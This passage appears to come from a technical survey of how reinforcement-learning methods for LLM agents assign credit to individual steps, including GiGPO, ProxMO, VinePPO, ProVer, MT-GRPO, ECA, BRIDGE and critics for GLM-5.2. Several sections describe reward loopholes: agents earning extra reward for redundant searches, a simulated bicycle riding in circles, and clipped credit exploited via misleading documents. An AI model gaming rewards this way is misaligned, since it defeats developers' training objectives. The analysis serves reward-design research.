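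GiGPO scored 7 to 14 points higher than GRPO and added about half a second to training iterations of about six minutes. Removing either advantage lowered success. Without the step advantage, success fell most on harder tasks, such as those with two objects to move.

Some of the gain may come from teaching the agent not to waste moves. States often repeat because the agent took a useless action or went in a circle, and discounting scores these moves lower than direct ones. Early in training on ALFWorld, more than a fifth of the groups contained ten or more visits to the same state. Since there were only eight attempts, at least one must have returned to a state it had already visited.

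Late in training, most groups contained six to eight visits, because the attempts had begun to follow nearly the same path. If all eight attempts take the same action from a state, their returns differ only because of what happens later, so the step advantage rewards or punishes that action at random. To address this, *AdaStep* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in returns at each state comes from the choice of action, and gives the step advantage less weight where that share is small.

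### When states rarely repeat

An action from a state that occurs only once has nothing to be compared with, so its step advantage is zero and GiGPO treats it as GRPO would. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that 30 to 36% of steps on ALFWorld came from such states throughout training. The share would probably be higher on the open web, where pages change between visits.

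GiGPO's definition of "the same state" is loose, though a stricter one would leave even more steps without a comparison. The agents in these experiments also see their last two observations and actions, which GiGPO ignores when it matches states. Suppose two attempts reach the same coffee machine with a mug, but only one has washed it. Putting the mug in the machine completes the task in only one attempt, so the same action gets a positive step advantage in that attempt and a negative one in the other. He, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* that such mismatches distort the step advantages, though GRPO's advantages were further off. They also found that groups with fully matching histories are rare and small.

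They solve this by comparing each action within several nested groups, which range from all visits to the same state down to those with the same recent history. Closer matches get more weight. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compare actions only when the whole history matches. For actions without such a match, they give credit for moving to a state from which attempts tend to do better. *Back to the Definition* (2026) merges the attempts into a graph, on the grounds that an average over a few visits is too noisy.

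Fang and colleagues' method, ProxMO, replaces exact matching with similarity. It compares the words in two state descriptions, giving rare words more weight, and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. The baseline for an action is then a weighted average of the returns from all attempts at the task at the same step number:

baseline = Σ wⱼ Rⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(similarityⱼ / 0.1).

Dividing by 0.1 makes the weights fall quickly as similarity drops. A state with a similarity of 0.9 counts about 37% as much as an exact match, and one with a similarity of 0.5 counts less than 1% as much. As the formula is written, the average also includes the action's own return, with a similarity of 1. If the seven other attempts all have a similarity of 0.9, the step advantage is 72% of the gap between the action's return and their average. At a similarity of 0.5, it is less than 5% of that gap. ProxMO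 uses near matches that GiGPO would discard, but it gives almost no step signal to an isolated state.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProxMO succeeded 90.6% of the time on ALFWorld and 67.1% on WebShop, compared with 85.2% and 62.3% for GiGPO in the same experiments. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 94.5% and 76.5%, compared with 89.5% and 74.8% for GiGPO. Training took about 1% longer than with GRPO. ProxMO also adjusts each attempt's advantage for task difficulty, but with the published settings this changes the advantage by at most 2.3%. Removing the similarity baseline reduced performance more than removing that adjustment.

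Two pages can have nearly the same text but describe different situations, such as when an item is "in stock" on one and "out of stock" on the other. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), which matches states by summaries, acknowledges that coarse matching can group states whose differences affect the outcome.

### Reruns from a chosen point: VinePPO

A developer can also return the model to a chosen point and let it continue several times, instead of waiting for separate attempts to reach the same point. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this for single written solutions to mathematics problems, where returning to a point only requires giving the model the text written up to that point.

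VinePPO divides a solution into reasoning steps and runs nine continuations from each intermediate point. The share that reach the right answer estimates the value of that point, and a step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, the step's advantage is 5/9, or about +0.56. The model does not train on these continuations.

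VinePPO beat PPO and GRPO on two mathematics benchmarks. The continuations made each iteration take up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. But each update was more effective, so VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and a third with the smaller one.

Feeding the text back does not restore the model's internal state exactly, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups its calculations. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how this affects estimates for single tokens about which the model had been unsure. Among estimates that were not zero throughout, 34 to 49% changed sign, or moved to or from zero, when the server recomputed the text instead of resuming the stored state. When the server resumed the stored state twice,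 9 to 23% changed in this way. The errors averaged about zero, so they matter little to a method that averages over many steps, but they can change which steps a method selects as important. A server setting that fixes the order of the calculations eliminated the errors.

For agents, the larger obstacle is the amount of work required. Nine reruns from every point of a 30-turn attempt would add about 270 partial attempts, and the environment would have to be restored to the right point before each one. Much of this work would probably be wasted, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of success.

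### ProVer: letting a judge choose where to rerun

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a language model to choose where to spend the reruns. Since such judges often pick the wrong step, its choice earns no credit until the reruns support it. Their method, ProVer, works as follows:

1. It selects groups in which one, two or three of the eight attempts succeeded, and takes the shortest success.
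2. A judge reads that attempt in full, along with short previews of the failures, which it can search and open. It looks for a mistake that several failures share, then picks the shortest run of turns, at most four, with which the successful attempt avoided that mistake. The run can't include the final turn.
3. The algorithm restores the agent and its environment to the moment before this segment and runs the current agent from there eight times. It does the same from the moment after the segment.
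4. The difference between the two success rates estimates the segment's advantage.
5. If the estimate is positive, the algorithm adds it to the GRPO advantage of every token the agent wrote in the segment. If not, the advantages stay as they were.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Jung and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO gives every token in a successful attempt +0.75. If two of eight reruns from before a segment succeed, and six of eight from after it, the tokens in that segment get another 0.5, for a total of 1.25.

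Eight reruns from each point give a rough estimate of how much a segment changes the chance of success. If the true chance is one half both before and after the segment, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25 and is positive 40% of the time. Because ProVer ignores negative estimates, this useless segment earns an average bonus of about 0.1. Jung and colleagues acknowledge the bias, and they prove only that the raw difference, before negative values are dropped, is correct on average.

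### What the reruns gained and cost

Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The table shows the larger model's success rate or accuracy on each task, then each model's average over the three tasks.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average, 4B | Average, 2B |
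|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% | 60.1% | 54.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 93.3% | 44.9% | 41.2% | 59.8% | 53.6% |
| GiGPO | 97.0% | 40.9% | 41.8% | 59.9% | 55.5% |
| Reruns at fixed points | 94.3% | 47.5% | 39.9% | 60.6% | 50.4% |
| Judge's scores used directly | 95.3% | 48.1% | 43.5% | 62.3% | 54.3% |
| ProVer | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% | 64.4% | 59.4% |

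The average was 5.4 percentage points higher than GRPO's with the smaller model (a 9.91% relative increase) and 4.3 points higher with the larger one (7.12%). Extra attempts alone did not help. GiGPO did well on ALFWorld, but with the larger model it scored below GRPO on WebShop, so its earlier gains on WebShop do not carry over to every model and setup.

ProVer did better than either reruns or a judge alone. Its advantage over reruns from fixed points may not come entirely from where the reruns start, because the fixed-point method also skips tokens the model was already confident about. A more direct test kept ProVer's reruns but used random segments instead of the ones the judge chose. The larger model then averaged 59.7%, slightly worse than with GRPO. On SearchQA, only 19.5% of the random segments received a positive estimate, compared with 62.5% of those chosen by the standard judge,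 GPT-5.4-mini. The full-size GPT-5.4 was no better as a judge, and a 9-billion-parameter model did about as well on ALFWorld but worse on the other two tasks.

With the larger model, ProVer generated 2.4% more text than GRPO on ALFWorld, 11.6% more on WebShop and 16.8% more on SearchQA. Each update also took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on SearchQA. The judge cost 4 to 11 cents per update, or about $4 to $11 for a training run of 100 updates.

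ProVer adds little computation, partly because few groups qualify. On ALFWorld, matching ProVer's budget for the larger model took less than one extra attempt per group on average. A group that qualifies uses 16 reruns, so only about one group in twenty can have qualified, or roughly 75 in the whole run. A 4.5-point gain in success rate is surprising from so few bonuses. Some of it could be chance, because the published error ranges come from three evaluation runs and may not include variation between training runs. ProVer also does nothing for tasks on which all eight attempts fail.

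### When a comparison measures an action's effect

Zhang defines the effect of an action a by comparing it with an alternative a′:

Δ = average of [ R(a) − R(a′) ], starting from the same full state.

The definition must specify how the alternative is chosen and what happens afterward, including which policy continues, how many steps it can take and how the result is scored. Zhang then proves two results about when Δ can be determined from data.

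Suppose a developer tries two actions from the same point, restoring the full state before each one, including any hidden files or databases. If both branches then follow the same rules, the average difference in their rewards is an unbiased estimate of Δ.

ProVer restores the full state, but it also assumes that the same actions always lead to the same place, because it reruns the agent from where the segment ended instead of repeating the segment. On the slippery ice of Frozen Lake, a move would earn a bonus if the agent happened to slide toward the goal. Such luck would be common in ProVer's data because it draws segments only from successful attempts. Repeating the segment's actions several times from its starting point would average out the luck.

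GiGPO compares actions in existing records, which requires stronger conditions. The agent must sometimes take each action from the matched state. Among matched visits, the agent's choice must also be unrelated to anything else that affects the result. Zhang's negative result uses the hidden coin toss mentioned earlier to show what can happen otherwise.

Suppose an agent ships parcels, half to a city and half to an island. It reads the address, sends city parcels by courier and island parcels by post, and always succeeds. The log omits the address. It therefore shows the same text before every choice, each option chosen half the time, and a reward of 1 every time. Two different worlds would produce this log:

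| Destination | Choice | Reward | Other choice, world A | Other choice, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Courier | 1 | Post would earn 0 | Post would earn 1 |
| Island | Post | 1 | Courier would earn 1 | Courier would earn 0 |

In world A, the courier would always succeed and the post only half the time, so choosing the courier has an average effect of +1/2. In world B, the effect is −1/2. Sending one city parcel by post in a rerun would distinguish the two worlds.

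The problem arises because the agent acted on something the comparison leaves out. This can happen in GiGPO when it matches only the current screen, since the agent may be acting on what it saw one or two steps earlier. Matching everything the agent read before acting would remove the problem, because any remaining variation in its choice would come from random sampling, but such matches are rare. Zhang therefore treats GiGPO's results as support for its grouping in the tests Feng and colleagues ran, but not as proof that step advantages measure what each action contributed.

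Even a perfect rerun measures an action's effect only relative to an alternative. GiGPO and ProVer use the agent's usual behavior as that alternative, so an action's advantage depends on how often the agent already takes it. In the guess-or-ask example with q = 0.5, the advantage of asking is 0.1 for an assistant that asks half the time and 0.02 for one that asks 90% of the time.

The effect of an action also depends on the policy that follows it. Suppose the assistant asks a question half the time but uses only one reply in ten. Its chance of success is 0.38 before it asks and 0.36 afterward. Even if a judge correctly identified the question as the decisive action in one successful attempt, the question would tend not to earn a bonus from the reruns, because this assistant usually doesn't use the reply.

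A longer segment could avoid this. If the assistant used the reply in a separate turn before giving the final answer, a segment covering both turns would raise the chance of success from 0.38 to 0.9. Asking the question and using the reply would then both earn a bonus of about 0.52, which could help the assistant learn two actions that are worthwhile only together. ProVer allows such segments but tells the judge to choose the shortest one that avoids the mistake. On SearchQA, the judges' segments averaged between 1.0 and 1.5 turns.

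## Rewarding searches for the evidence they find

Reruns estimate an action's value by repeating the rest of the task. Searches can be checked with less computation, because a developer who has the right answer can see immediately whether the returned documents help.

### Separate rewards for the search and the answer

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that could search Wikipedia once before answering a factual question. The search earned 0.2 if the tool ran without an error and another 0.5 if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the results. The final response earned 0.5 for containing an accepted answer, 1.0 for matching one exactly, and up to 0.4 for correct formatting.

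The simplest way to use these rewards is to add them and train on the total with GRPO. Suppose the agent makes two well-formatted attempts at a question. In one, the search finds the answer but the agent misreads the page, so the attempt receives 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. In the other, the search finds nothing useful but the agent remembers the answer, so the attempt receives 0.2 + 1.9 = 2.1. The advantages are −1 and +1, so training makes the good search less likely and the bad one more likely.

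MT-GRPO standardizes the two kinds of reward separately. The answer gets only the outcome advantage, while the search gets the outcome advantage plus its own advantage, with an adjustable weight. With equal weights, the good search now gets −1 + 1 = 0 and the bad one gets +1 − 1 = 0, while the answers keep their −1 and +1.

MT-GRPO matched the reference answer exactly on 50.1% of validation questions, compared with 33.5% when the model was trained on the merged total. With outcome rewards alone, the model ended up not using the search tool and got no exact matches. The abstract of the first version, from May 2025, gives 20 to 30% for these baselines, which is inconsistent with both the 33.5% and the zero.

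Merging the rewards should mostly add noise, because the search reward comes before the answer. But standardizing them separately also gives the search more weight, because it scales the small search rewards up to the same spread as the outcome rewards. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

In October 2025 the team released a revised version, *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to PPO and adds step rewards from a model judge. The PPO version places each step reward on the last token of its turn and the outcome reward on the last token of the trajectory. A token's advantage is the sum of the rewards still to come, minus the critic's prediction.

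The gains in the PPO experiments are much smaller. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained with step rewards averaged 44.7% exact matches over seven question sets, compared with 43.2% for outcome rewards alone and 42.9% for merged rewards. Better formatting may explain some of the gain, since 99.9% of the agent's outputs had the required format, compared with 89.5% for outcome rewards alone. Zeng and colleagues also took the merged-reward result from another paper, which used different step rewards. The effect was larger in their Sokoban test, where agents solved 65.6% of puzzles with separate rewards, 50.8% with merged rewards and 38.3% with outcome rewards alone.

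They also tried cutting each trajectory into single turns and training on every turn as an independent example. With step rewards, accuracy fell to 29.3%, and these agents often earned high step rewards but low outcome rewards. Cutting up the trajectories also lowered accuracy with outcome rewards alone (to 33.5%), so the step rewards were not the only cause of the drop.

The judge's scoring rules let an agent earn extra reward for unnecessary searches. A search earns 0.1 for correct format and 0.3 for useful information, minus 0.1 for every search so far, including the current one. If the first search is useful, it earns 0.3. If the agent then runs two more searches that return equally useful pages, it earns another 0.2 and 0.1, although it already had what it needed. Removing the search penalty made training unstable, and tripling it lowered accuracy, so a developer has to tune the penalty.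 *StepSearch* (2025) penalizes redundant results directly, but its rewards also use reference keywords that someone has to prepare for each part of a question.

### Scoring the documents alone

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, need only the question and its reference answer. Their method, ECA, values a search as follows:

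1. After the search, the algorithm collects all the documents the agent has seen so far and removes duplicates.
2. It gives a frozen copy of the current model a prompt containing only the question and these documents, D.
3. The copy writes nothing. The algorithm reads off the probability it gives to each of the L tokens of the reference answer and averages their logarithms:

   Φ(D) = (1/L) Σ log π(answer token | question, D, earlier answer tokens).

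4. The change in Φ measures what the search added.

If the answer is a single token, a rise in its probability from 2% to 37% raises Φ from about −4 to −1.

Some earlier methods compute the same likelihood from the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, so an agent could raise its score by writing down a guess. With ECA, new wording changes Φ only if it brings in new documents. Φ is also less crude than checking whether the answer appears in the results, because a page that mentions the right name in an unrelated context may barely change Φ.

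### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding each search by the change it makes in Φ prevents an agent from earning extra by lowering Φ and raising it again, which it could do if only useful searches were rewarded. Suppose Φ starts at −4 and moves to −2, −3 and −1 over three searches. The changes are +2, −1 and +2. They form a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate values cancel, so the total is the final value minus the starting value, or 3. If the algorithm counted losses as zero, the total would be 4.

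In 1998, the designers of a simulated bicycle rewarded it for driving toward a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the problem with a task in which every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, for a total of 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If a step back also loses the bonus of 3, the round trip earns −2, the same as with no bonus.

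Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general rule. Choose any function Φ of the situation, called a potential, and add to the reward for moving from situation s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount per step. The best policies with the added reward are then exactly the best policies without it. When γ is 1, the reason is the telescoping sum. Every trajectory starts with the same potential and, in the theorem, finishes in the same final state, so the added rewards total the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The earlier result that advantages are safe step rewards fits this rule, since an advantage is on average the reward plus the change in value, with V as the potential.

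ECA does not meet the theorem's conditions. Its trajectories end with different documents and so different potentials, which means an agent that ends with better evidence gets more reward even if its answer is wrong. The algorithm could restore the guarantee by setting every trajectory to the same potential once the agent answers. But the changes in potential from any search onward would then add up to a constant minus the potential before that search. The search can't affect this sum, so the sum would act only as a baseline, and a group of failed attempts would again give the agent nothing to learn from on average. With ECA, the agent can learn from failures because ECA changes the objective to reward good evidence as well as right answers.

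Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ECA is not true potential-based shaping because they standardize and clip the credit. Replacing the frozen copy after each update is less of a concern because, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theory in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

### Step and Horizon

ECA credits a search with its own change in Φ plus all later changes, because one search can make the next one possible. Both versions of ECA count decreases in Φ instead of setting them to zero. ECA-Step limits each change to between −2 and +2 before adding them up, while ECA-Horizon adds the full changes. Both then divide the sum by 6, which is the clipping limit (2) multiplied by the maximum number of searches (3). For example, if the potentials are −4, −2, −3 and −1, the changes are +2, −1 and +2, so both versions give the first search 3/6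 = 0.5.

ECA-Horizon and ECA-Step differ when a change exceeds 2 in either direction. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the changes are +4, −3 and 0. ECA-Horizon gives the first search 1/6, but ECA-Step clips the changes to +2, −2 and 0, so the search gets nothing. Clipping can also bring back the loophole from the bicycle example. If Φ goes from −1 to −5, then to −3 and back to −1, the true total is 0, but ECA-Step counts −2 + 2 + 2 = 2. An agent could therefore gain credit by finding misleading documents and then repairing the damage in two smaller steps, although the gain would be small because the agent is limited to three searches and this credit has a small weight.

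The algorithm then randomly splits the eight attempts at the same question into two halves of four and standardizes the credit in each half against the other half, so that an unusually good search does not raise its own baseline. It limits the result to between −2 and +2. If a search returned only documents the agent had already seen, the algorithm removes any positive credit, because a repeated query could otherwise receive credit for a good search that follows it. It then multiplies the credit by 0.1 and adds it to the GRPO advantage of the search query and the reasoning before it. The final answer gets only the GRPO advantage.

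Suppose all eight attempts fail, but in one of them the first search raises Φ from −4 to −1, while no other search changes it. GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of 0, but ECA rewards the good search, so the agent still learns to search better. The good search has a credit of 0.5, and the first searches of the four attempts in the other half have a credit of 0. ECA compares the good search with those four and treats their standard deviation as 0.25, the minimum it allows, so the standardized credit is 2 and the good search gets +0.2. The four first searches are compared with the half that contains the good search, so each gets −0.05.

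### How much the evidence signal helps

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows exact matches averaged over seven question sets. Like GRPO, RLOO gives the whole trajectory one score, but it does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.75% | 29.93% |
| GRPO | 37.19% | 37.82% |
| RLOO | 35.43% | 40.56% |
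| GiGPO | 36.96% | 41.09% |
| ECA-Step | 38.05% | 41.65% |
| ECA-Horizon | 38.22% | 42.62% |

ECA-Horizon beat GRPO by 1.03 points with the smaller model and 4.80 with the larger one. The smaller gain is hard to interpret because GRPO and RLOO, which both give every action the same score, differ by more than that. With the larger model, RLOO achieved more than half of the same gain over GRPO, so ECA-Horizon led RLOO by only 2.06 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model benefits more because it also does the scoring, and a stronger model judges the documents better.

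About 40% of the groups in the smaller model's training contained only failures, and ECA-Horizon produced a training signal in 97.8% of them. But a signal alone did not ensure a gain in accuracy, which also depended on how the algorithm applied and scaled the credit. When the algorithm applied ECA-Step's credit only to the words of the query, not to the reasoning before it, nearly all the failed groups still had a signal, but accuracy was 35.27%, below GRPO's. Standardizing over all eight attempts instead of the opposite half also reduced the algorithm's accuracy, to 36.01%.

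Fewer wasted searches may explain part of the smaller model's improvement. It repeated a query on 42.4% of questions with GRPO, compared with 24.8% with ECA-Horizon. This can't explain the larger model's gain, because that model repeated queries more often with ECA-Horizon (8.4% of questions) than with GRPO (0.7%).

*IG-Search* (2026), another method that rewards searches for information gain, averaged 43.0% on seven question sets with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 42.1% for GiGPO. GiGPO scored 37.0% in the ECA experiments, so scores from different papers don't reliably show which method is better.

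### Documents that help only together

One test question was where the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV is located. The agent needed one document to learn that the country is Cabo Verde and another to learn that it lies in the central Atlantic. The GRPO-trained agent found the name, repeated its first query twice and answered "Cabo Verde". After finding the name, the ECA-trained agent searched for the country's location and answered correctly.

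For a question like this, suppose Φ is −4 with one document or none and −1 with both. Rewarding each search by the change in Φ gives the earlier search 0 and the later one +3. If the agent found the documents in the opposite order, the two searches would swap rewards, even though the agent needs both documents. A Shapley split would give each search 1.5.

ECA reduces this problem by passing later changes back, so both searches start with a credit of 3/6 = 0.5. But if the agent had begun with an irrelevant search that returned new pages, that search would also have received 0.5. ECA can tell the useful search from the irrelevant one only by comparing many attempts, as GRPO does.

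If no attempt reaches the second document, even that comparison fails. Finding the country's name then leaves Φ at −4, so it earns no more reward than finding nothing. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method. A search for the name, like the clarifying question in the opening example, earns credit only once the agent has some chance of following it up.

### When the retriever is at fault

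A good query can also go unrewarded because the retriever, the model that picks documents for a query, returned the wrong ones. Training then penalizes the agent's actions for the retriever's mistake. *BRIDGE* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the information-credit gap. ECA has the same gap because it keeps the retriever fixed and judges each search by the documents it returns.

BRIDGE trains the retriever along with the agent. Like ECA, it uses the likelihood of the reference answer, but to adjust the retriever's ranking. For each search, it raises

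Σ ρ(d) × p(answer | d), summed over the top candidate documents d,

where ρ(d) is the retriever's weight on a document and p is the agent's probability of the right answer after the conversation so far and that document. Suppose the retriever puts 0.9 on a document that gives the answer a probability of 0.1, and 0.1 on one that gives it 0.8. The sum is 0.17. Swapping the weights raises it to 0.73. BRIDGE also trains the retriever on the outcome reward, then updates the agent with ordinary GRPO.

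Xiao and colleagues found that tuning the retriever before training the agent helped more than tuning it afterward. On some question sets, tuning it afterward gave worse results than not tuning it at all. An agent can learn to reason from evidence only when its searches return that evidence. Alternating between tuning the retriever and training the agent throughout training worked better still. With 3-billion-parameter models, BRIDGE averaged 41.5% exact matches, compared with 34.4% for the strongest competing method. With 7-billion-parameter models, the averages were 48.2% and 45.9%. The gains were largest on questions that require several documents.

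BRIDGE makes retrieval failures rarer but does not identify them. When the retriever returns the wrong documents and the attempt fails, GRPO still penalizes every action. BRIDGE also requires control of the retriever, which a developer using a commercial search engine does not have.

*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) describes a way to check whether a search failed because the document collection does not contain the answer. The algorithm writes queries from the reference answer and sends them through the same search system. The check affects only the 2 to 3% of attempts in which the agent answered correctly although no search result contained the answer. If the new queries find the answer, the algorithm penalizes the agent for not finding support. If they also fail, it treats the answer as missing from the collection and leaves the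 attempt out of the update. The test is somewhat unfair to the agent, because a query that contains the answer may find a document that no reasonable query without it would.

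## Predicting success partway through: GLM-5.2 and the return of the critic

ECA can score a search before the attempt ends because the developer has a reference answer to check the documents against. Many agent tasks, such as repairing software, have no such reference for intermediate steps. A critic can still score those steps because it learns from final rewards alone. The change in its predicted reward across an action becomes the action's advantage, as in VinePPO but without the reruns. Z.ai returned to a critic in 2026 to train its agent model GLM-5.2.

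### How predictions become advantages

Let V(s_t) be the critic's prediction before action t, r_t the reward that arrives right after the action, and γ the discount per step. The temporal-difference error is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

With a pure outcome reward and no discount, this is the change in predicted reward. For the last action, it is the final reward minus the last prediction.

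Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug in four turns, and the critic initially predicts a 0.4 chance of success. The agent reads the error report, and the prediction rises to 0.5. It finds the faulty file, and the prediction rises to 0.8. It then makes an edit that breaks other code, and the prediction falls to 0.3. Finally, it repairs the edit and earns a reward of 1. The four prediction errors are +0.1, +0.3, −0.5 and +0.7, which add up to 0.6, the final reward minus the first prediction. A shared advantage with a baseline of 0.4 would give all four actions +0.6, including the bad edit.

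Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds to each error a shrinking share of the errors that follow it:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. The table shows its effect on the example, with γ = 1.

| Action | Prediction before | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the error report | 0.4 | +0.10 | +0.21 | +0.60 |
| Find the faulty file | 0.5 | +0.30 | +0.23 | +0.50 |
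| Make the bad edit | 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Repair the edit | 0.3 | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.70 |

At λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, and each action's credit is the final reward minus the prediction made just before it. The bad edit then gets positive credit because the attempt succeeded.

A low λ avoids this but relies on the critic. Suppose the critic always predicts 0.8 once the agent has found the file, when the true chance is 0.5. At λ = 0, finding the file gets 0.3 too much credit in every attempt, and more data does not help. The critic's mistake raises that action's error and lowers the next action's error by the same amount. GAE weights the next error by λ, so only (1 − λ) of the mistake remains, which is 0.15 at λ = 0.5 and zero at λ = 1. The edit that follows gets 0.3 too little credit at any λ, but there the mistake acts as a baseline and does not bias the average update.

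A high λ adds noise from later turns. With an exact critic, the errors of different turns are uncorrelated. If each has a standard deviation of 0.2, the first action's advantage has a standard deviation of 0.2 at λ = 0, 0.23 at λ = 0.5 and 0.4 at λ = 1. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with exact predictions the average update points in the right direction for any λ, so the choice of λ risks bias only because real critics make mistakes.

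Language-model training usually applies GAE from token to token, so even a λ of 0.95 passes back less than 1% of an error that occurs 100 tokens later. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses λ = 1 − 1/(1.5 × length). The first token of a response then receives about half of the last token's error, whether the response has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. The method also skips the tokens that tools and other parts of the environment produce, and connects the last token of each action directly to the first token of the next.

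### Why Z.ai changed its method

Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article about GLM-5.2. The new model's tasks ran so long that the team divided single attempts into pieces, which made it hard to average over attempts. The team therefore switched to PPO with a critic, which judges each attempt individually. Two technical papers, whose lead authors were interns at Z.ai, describe methods used to train GLM-5.2. Hou and colleagues present SAO, and Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) present CompactionRL.

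The pieces come from context compaction, in which the agent summarizes a history that has grown too long, as in SUPO. In CompactionRL, each new piece starts from the summary and roughly the last two turns, and an attempt can have up to three breaks. One attempt at a task may therefore fit in a single piece while another needs four. The later pieces also start from different summaries, so the group's average reward is a poor baseline for any one of them. A critic can instead predict the outcome from the summary itself.

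Group comparison also wastes time. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 team, 2026) had already separated the generation of attempts from training so that both could run at once. GRPO works poorly in such a system because no attempt in a group can enter training until the slowest has finished, and by then the model has changed. Compaction makes finishing times even more uneven. SAO runs one attempt per task and trains on it as soon as it ends.

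GRPO is still possible despite this. SUPO handles compaction without a critic, but it gives every piece of an attempt the same advantage, so it can't distinguish a good summary from a bad one within that attempt. In a test by Li and colleagues, changing only the model that wrote the summaries raised success on software repairs from 49.0% to 55.5%.

CompactionRL trains the summaries and the ordinary actions on the same final reward. It computes GAE separately for each piece, as if the final reward came at the end of that piece, and then multiplies the result by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later pieces. With γ = 1, λ = 0.99999 and 50,000 later tokens, the multiplier is about 0.61. This keeps the pieces independent, so they can be processed in parallel. But it is only an approximation, because it shrinks the whole advantage, including the change in prediction right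 after an action, which GAE over the whole attempt would count in full.

### The evidence from smaller models

Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists a score of 81.0 for GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 62.0 for GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2 also has a million-token context and a changed architecture, so the difference doesn't show how much the critic contributed. Neither that page nor the two papers compare GLM-5.2 with a version trained with GRPO.

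The papers do make such comparisons on smaller models. Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with SAO and with GRPO, using the same clipping rule for both.

| Test | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics with Python | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME, mathematics with Python | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 27.0% | 29.8% |

The two runs differed in more than the critic. Both used 128 attempts per update, but SAO spread them over 128 tasks, while GRPO made eight attempts at each of 16. Greater variety and fresher data could explain part of SAO's lead, which appeared only after about 400 steps. The clipping rule also mattered. Without it, GRPO collapsed at about 160 steps, and an older method with a critic collapsed at about 90.

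In another test, Hou and colleagues kept one attempt per task but replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards on that task. The model scored 79.8% on AIME and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, close to the 80.4% and 53.3% it had before reinforcement learning. Training on single attempts needs a better baseline than this average. The test does not show how much of the critic's benefit comes from a good baseline for the whole attempt and how much from distinguishing between actions within it.

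Li and colleagues compared CompactionRL with their own version of SUPO on GLM-4.5-Air, an older Z.ai model. CompactionRL solved 66.4% of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and SUPO solved 61.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scores were 26.2% and 21.3%. Besides using a critic, CompactionRL weights every token equally. When Li and colleagues averaged the training loss within each piece instead, its scores fell to 60.0% and 21.3%, no better than SUPO's, so the critic was not enough by itself to beat SUPO. Leaving out the multiplier for later tokens gave 63.0% and 22.5%.

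### Values for turns and values for tokens

A critic can predict the outcome once per turn or before every token. Per-turn predictions match the points where the environment replies, while per-token predictions can also locate a mistake inside a long message. ArCHer (2024), an early two-level design, learns values for whole messages and uses them to guide a lower-level policy that chooses the tokens.

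Experiments comparing tokens and turns have had conflicting results. In Hou and colleagues' experiments on mathematics with Python, a model trained with a token-level critic reached 89.8% on AIME after 400 steps, while models trained with two turn-level versions reached 85.8% and 87.3%. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a large advantage for turns on some other tasks. The table shows their success rates on Sokoban, with a 3-billion-parameter model that sees the board as an image, and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter model.

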